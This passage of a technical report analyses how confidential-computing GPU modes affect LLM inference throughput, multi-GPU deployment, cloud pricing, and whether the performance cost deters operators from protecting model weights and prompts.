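Splitting a model across fewer GPUs can raise total throughput by much more than confidential mode lowers it. On four GPUs, the confidential MiniMax server produced 2,420 tokens per second with 32 simultaneous requests. Two of these four-GPU copies on an eight-GPU machine could handle 64 requests at about 4,840 tokens per second, if they didn't slow each other down. A single copy across all eight GPUs produced 3,943 tokens per second with 64 requests, so the two copies would be 23% faster. This only works if the model fits on four GPUs with enough memory left for its KV caches.

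### Serving across several machines

Larger deployments often use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the processor. Plain Kata can arrange a guest's devices to support this, according to Superuser. GPU confidential mode blocks it on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested. Data sent to a GPU in another machine therefore has to go from the first GPU to its processor, across the network to the second machine's processor, and then to the second GPU. Both transfers between processor and GPU use the slow encrypted path.

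This is a particular problem for servers that run prefill and decode on separate machines. Operators do this so that long prompts don't interrupt answers already in progress, but the prefill machine then has to send each request's KV cache to the decode machine. With RDMA, a 400 Gbit/s network could deliver a 1.1 GiB cache, the size in Yin and Wang's cache test, in about 24 milliseconds. At 10 GB per second, each crossing between processor and GPU would take about 118 milliseconds, or 236 for both. Sending the cache in pieces could overlap the crossings, and several GPU contexts could speed up each one.

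That is only an estimate, because neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang measured serving across machines. Within one machine, Yin and Wang found that two GPUs in a confidential VM exchanged data at 510 GB per second over NVLink. With NVLink disabled, NVIDIA's communication library switched to ordinary network software, and the rate fell to about 10 MB per second. Direct device assignment through TDISP could eventually allow RDMA in confidential mode if both the GPU and the network card support it.

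### Multi-GPU Kata pods

Confidential Kata pods could originally use only one GPU each, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, which covers an earlier release. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists multi-GPU pods for the H100 and H200 in Protected PCIe mode and for the B200. The RTX Pro 6000 is limited to one GPU per pod, and the B300 is still not listed. The multi-GPU results from NVIDIA and from Verma and Drean therefore come from hardware that the pod architecture does not officially support.

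In NVIDIA's Kata stack, a multi-GPU pod has to take all of its host's GPUs, so the sample pod description in *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* requests eight GPUs, four switches and 128 GiB of memory. The stack does not support smaller groups like the ones Yin and Wang set up with other software. An operator who wants two four-GPU copies of a model would have to run both in one pod, where they would share a kernel and a compromise of one could expose the other.

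All these multi-GPU tests ran in confidential VMs without Kata. NVIDIA's VM had 256 virtual processors, split into two groups to match the server's two physical processors. NVIDIA also advises operators to tie virtual processors to physical cores. A Kata pod with its default of one virtual processor would probably perform far worse, so the operator would need to reproduce this configuration to expect similar results.

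## Whether the cost deters operators from protecting model weights

If confidential mode cuts throughput by 3%, an operator needs about 3% more GPUs for the same output, and if it cuts throughput by half, twice as many. It is harder to establish whether this has deterred any operators. Several companies accept the slowdown and sell services built on confidential mode, and none of the companies and researchers cited here names an operator that rejected it because of speed. This is weak evidence that speed doesn't deter operators, since a company that decides against a security measure has little reason to announce it.

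### GPUs needed for the same output

To keep total output constant,

GPUs needed = GPUs needed in normal mode / (1 − throughput loss).

The table applies this to a fleet of 1,000 GPUs that runs all year. It prices each GPU at $4.79 an hour, the price that Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* listed in September 2026 for a machine with one H100 on the cheaper "flex-start" plan. At that price, the original fleet costs $42.0 million a year.

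| Throughput loss | A test with a similar loss | Extra GPUs | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Patched SGLang on eight B200s | 31 | $1.3 million |
| 17.5% | Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100 | 212 | $8.9 million |
| 35% | Unmodified SGLang on one B200 | 538 | $22.6 million |
| 50% | Unmodified vLLM on eight B300s, one request at a time | 1,000 | $42.0 million |

For busy servers, Verma and Drean suggest planning for overheads of about 14% on Hopper and 25% to 30% on Blackwell. They don't say whether these are increases in time per token or losses of throughput. To handle the same load, an operator needs those same percentages of extra GPUs if they are increases in time per token, but about 16% more GPUs on Hopper and 33% to 43% more on Blackwell if they are losses of throughput.

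The formula assumes that the fleet has no spare capacity. An operator whose servers are never more than 80% busy could absorb a 17.5% loss without buying more hardware, although requests would queue for longer at peak times. A small fleet can need a larger percentage increase in servers than the formula gives. Because a multi-GPU Kata pod takes a whole server, an operator with ten full servers and a 3% loss has to buy an eleventh, a 10% increase.

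Adding GPUs doesn't necessarily restore the speed each user sees. In the one-request test with unmodified vLLM, each token took more than twice as long. A second server would let the operator answer a second user at the same time, but it wouldn't speed up either response.

### What the clouds charge

Some clouds also charge more per hour for confidential machines. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* sets a separate fee for each virtual processor, each gibibyte of memory and each GPU. For the one-H100 machine, which has 26 virtual processors and 234 GiB of memory, the flex-start fees add up to $0.51 an hour, or 10.7% of the ordinary price. (Google had scheduled new flex-start prices for November 2026, so the percentage may have changed.) The customer pays this on every GPU, including the extra ones:

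cost relative to normal = (1 + surcharge) / (1 − throughput loss).

With a 10.7% surcharge, the four losses in the table raise the cost of the same output by 14%, 34%, 70% and 121%. If the loss is below 9.7%, the surcharge adds more to the cost than the slowdown does.

At these prices, a million output tokens from the Mistral server that Wang and colleagues tested on Google Cloud would cost $0.91 in normal mode and $1.19 in confidential mode. The cost per token rises 30%, although throughput falls only 15%.

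Azure seems to charge nothing extra for a confidential H100 machine. *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*, a page from the independent price tracker CloudPrice, listed it at $6.98 an hour in the East US 2 region in November 2026. CloudPrice's *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* listed the same price in May for the ordinary version, which has as many virtual processors and as much memory. However, the confidential machine lacks the ordinary one's accelerated networking and is limited to 30,000 disk operations per second instead of 100,000.

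AWS adds 10% to the on-demand price for SEV-SNP on shared hardware and charges nothing extra when the customer rents the whole host. The surcharge affects only models that run on CPUs alone, because AWS's *Amazon EC2* lists SEV-SNP for three machine families, none with GPUs.

### Who pays for the protection

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats protecting users' data and protecting the model as independent goals, though one system can serve both. Whether an operator will accept the slowdown depends on which goal it has and on whose machines the model runs.

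A company that runs its own model on rented machines may want to hide the weights from the host. It both pays for the slowdown and benefits from the protection, so it can compare the two directly. Suppose the theft of its weights would cost it $1 billion (an invented figure). For the 1,000-GPU fleet, a 3% loss costs $1.3 million a year, so the protection pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 0.13 percentage points. With a 35% loss, it would have to lower that chance by 2.3 points. A company that counts only its own losses may still spend too little on protection, because the theft of a dangerous model would also harm the public.

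A service can also hide its users' prompts from itself and from its cloud provider. Its customers, who have sensitive data, pay for this through the price of the service. If anybody can download the model, the weights aren't secret, so only the privacy of the prompts can justify the cost.

The third arrangement puts a vendor's model on a customer's machines. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the vendor encrypts the container image with the model inside, and the image stays unusable until it reaches a machine that has passed attestation. This protects the vendor but slows down inference on the customer's GPUs. A customer who needs the model on site may accept even a 35% performance loss if the vendor would otherwise refuse to hand over the weights.

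### What operators have said and done

Tinfoil and Cohere have documented decisions to adopt confidential computing. Verma and Drean describe the overhead as a tax on every token Tinfoil serves. Tinfoil has responded by tuning the software, and in some experiments with vLLM it has cut the overhead for Gemma by 40%. But Tinfoil sells confidentiality, so its choice is weak evidence about operators for whom confidentiality is optional.

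Cohere, which develops its own language models, offers Model Vault Encrypted, which runs inference in confidential VMs. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that both prompts and model weights need protection, so Cohere has two reasons to accept the slowdown.

It is less clear whether Anthropic uses confidential inference throughout its fleet. Its paper with Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, sets out a reference design, which shows interest but not fleet-wide use. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer argues in the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk (Clinton, 2026) that AI will soon give software defenders a lasting advantage, as long as the weights of the models they rely on don't leak. He calls confidential computing "the control that protects the control", which is a strong reason to adopt it, but he does not announce a deployment.

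The measured losses would apply to only part of Anthropic's fleet, because Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as on NVIDIA GPUs. For accelerators without their own confidential mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an approach in which the operator attaches the accelerator to the processor's protected environment. The GPU benchmarks don't measure the speed of this approach.

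According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the think tank RAND also defines five security levels for protecting model weights and strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, "when available". These two levels are for models that have dangerous capabilities and that the most capable state attackers might try to steal. RAND's conditions include protection against physical attacks, encryption keys that the protected environment generates and keeps, and audited, signed code that does not leak the weights. The recommendation as summarised depends on availability and security, not speed, so a lab that follows it for such a model would plan for the slowdown rather than reject confidential computing because of it.

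An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives one writer's forecast of about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

### Surveys and practitioners' rankings

According to Superuser, NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser said in a 2025 talk that 66% of enterprises leave more than half of their private data unused, and he blamed a lack of trust. The account does not give the sample, the sponsor or the wording of the question. Even if the number is right, it does not show that speed is the barrier, because it concerns unused data and Kaiser attributed it to trust. To show that, a survey would have to ask operators who decided against confidential computing why they did so.

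*Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind* (Mishra, 2026) ranks five difficulties by how often they cause trouble: performance when a program moves a lot of data, verification across clouds, keeping attestation up to date, moving encrypted state between machines, and releasing keys. Mishra's slide numbers the list in both directions, so performance is either first or last. The ranking is also the judgement of one product manager at the software company Nutanix.

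Another of Mishra's slides gives the overhead as 0% to 7% for large models that stay loaded and 45% to 70% for "load-heavy workloads". The second range matches the normal server's lead over the confidential one in the model-swapping test on an H100. If the range came from that test, the slide overstates the loss, which was 31% to 41%. An operator who took 70% as the loss would expect to need more than three times as many GPUs, but the test implies at most 1.7 times as many.

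Chrapek and colleagues report that most earlier systems for protecting machine-learning models ran only part of the model in trusted hardware, and that the researchers who designed them gave poor performance as the reason. But those systems predate confidential GPUs and used much smaller models. Chrapek and colleagues also note that critics of trusted hardware usually object to its performance and the difficulty of programming for it.

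### Integration work

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) argues that confidential pods have suited large single-tenant fleets badly because operators have to adapt every workload to a confidential container runtime. Operators who don't already run their containers in VMs face the most work. The three authors work for Confidential.ai, which develops C8s as an alternative, so they have an interest in this explanation. But their own design also runs one confidential VM per pod by default, which gives some weight to what they say about that arrangement's drawbacks.

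In their comparison, a confidential VM around a whole Kubernetes node requires a new machine image, a signed list of permitted containers and some networking components. A VM around each pod requires the operator to manage separate measurements for each type of workload or customer, and a process for signing workloads. In a managed cloud, it also requires a second system to create the VMs, with its own quotas and failures.

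NVIDIA and Google describe the move as much easier. Kaiser presented it as "lift-and-shift", and Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* says that most AI workloads need no code changes. Both accounts can be right, because an inference server may run unmodified even if the operator has to change how the company builds, signs, deploys and monitors it.

Integration effort and speed are also hard to separate, because an operator can often trade one for the other. An unmodified server may run in confidential mode on the first day but lose a third of its throughput until somebody patches it or switches to an adapted engine. For the 1,000-GPU fleet, cutting the loss from 17.5% to 3% would save 181 GPUs, or $7.6 million a year, which would pay for a team of engineers. An operator with ten GPUs would save about $76,000 a year, which might not pay for one engineer, so small operators depend more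 on patches from others.

### Scaling, tools and networking

Slow pod starts can add more to an operator's bill than slower inference does. If every new pod needs a new VM, an operator with fluctuating traffic may keep some pods running idle. One idle server for every ten busy ones adds 10% to the bill, the same as a throughput loss of about 9%. Asad and colleagues say that a cloud provider takes tens of seconds to create the VM, and they mention such idle pools as the remedy.

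A confidential pod also needs a whole GPU, or a whole partition where the hardware supports partitioning. Two small models that each use 40% of a GPU could share one under ordinary Kubernetes, but they would typically need two GPUs in separate confidential pods. This doubles the number of GPUs, as a 50% throughput loss would, even if confidential mode slows neither model.

These arguments apply to confidential pods, but not necessarily to other ways of protecting weights. Asad and colleagues consider a confidential VM around the whole node attractive for a single tenant's busy inference servers, because several pods can then share the node's GPUs. An operator who rejects confidential Kata pods may have chosen such a VM instead, so low adoption of the pods would not show that weights are unprotected.

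Engineers also lose some of their usual tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that trusted environments disable breakpoints, traces and performance counters, since an attacker could use them to spy on the program. This makes slowdowns harder to diagnose, though Yin and Wang were able to profile vLLM in confidential mode. Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* lists other missing features, including backup, shared disks and live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine.

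For models that span several machines, networking can be the largest obstacle. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between rented confidential GPU machines, which lack RDMA, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones.

### Scarce hardware

Customers who rent from the largest clouds may not find a suitable machine, whatever the slowdown. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists two machine types. The one with H100s is available only on the flex-start plan or as spot capacity, which Google can reclaim at short notice. The other, with RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, is still in preview. Google's price list includes an on-demand fee of $1.10 an hour for confidential H100s, about 10% of the $10.92 that Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price* records for the ordinary machine. But according to Google's instructions, customers cannot buy confidential H100s on demand.

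When Google made its confidential H100s generally available, it offered them in one size, with a single GPU, in three zones. Microsoft lists one family of confidential GPU machines for Azure, and CloudPrice found the family's single-H100 size in four regions.

A single H100 has 80 or 94 GB of memory, while the Qwen model in NVIDIA's benchmark has about 400 GB of weights. To serve a model that size confidentially on these H100 machines, a customer would have to split it across several of them over the slow network. In practice, the customer would need another provider or their own servers. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 may ease this, since VentureBeat reports that it extends confidential computing across 72 GPUs in one rack.

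### Doubts about the protection

Even a 3% loss of performance is not worth accepting if the likely thief can get around the protection. Cohere's *Security Model* warns that some risks remain, including side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from timing or from the processor's caches. Mishra answers "Partly" when asked whether the technology is "just security theater", because the customer still has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a running machine can defeat current protections, and Asad and colleagues exclude such attackers from their threat model.

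Asad and colleagues observe that model owners mostly rely on licence agreements, compliance certificates and access controls. These don't reduce throughput, but they also don't prevent a determined insider from copying the weights. An operator who trusts its host may still consider them enough, and faster confidential GPUs would not change that operator's decision.

### When speed could decide the matter

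Overhead is most likely to deter an operator that runs a large fleet, cannot get more GPUs and already sells everything it can produce, because it loses revenue when throughput falls. If the 1,000-GPU fleet earns $100 million a year, a 17.5% drop in throughput reduces sales by $17.5 million, about twice the $8.9 million that extra GPUs would have cost.

Services that promise fast answers to single users could lose customers even if they had money for more hardware, because they have few requests to batch and often use speculative decoding, which confidential mode slows further. A poor first test may also deter operators. An engineer who has a month to make a recommendation and sees throughput fall by a third in confidential mode with an unmodified engine may never try the patches.

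The argument that the cost doesn't deter operators relies on measurements of servers with adapted software and a steady load. Their losses were mostly small, and close to the overhead that Chrapek and colleagues measured for running a model on processors in an ordinary VM. Cloud customers routinely accept the slowdown of an ordinary VM for the convenience of renting. On Google Cloud, the surcharge costs a customer with a 3% loss more than three times as much as the slowdown does. For such operators, integration work and the shortage of suitable machines look like larger obstacles than speed, although this is an inference from the costs and operators have not reported it.

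Direct device assignment, which would let the GPU bypass the bounce buffers, could show whether the slowdown deters operators. It should make confidential GPUs faster, but operators would still have to sign and attest workloads, and the processors would be no more trustworthy. If adoption then rises sharply among operators who already have suitable hardware, speed was probably holding them back. If adoption hardly changes, the other explanations become more likely.
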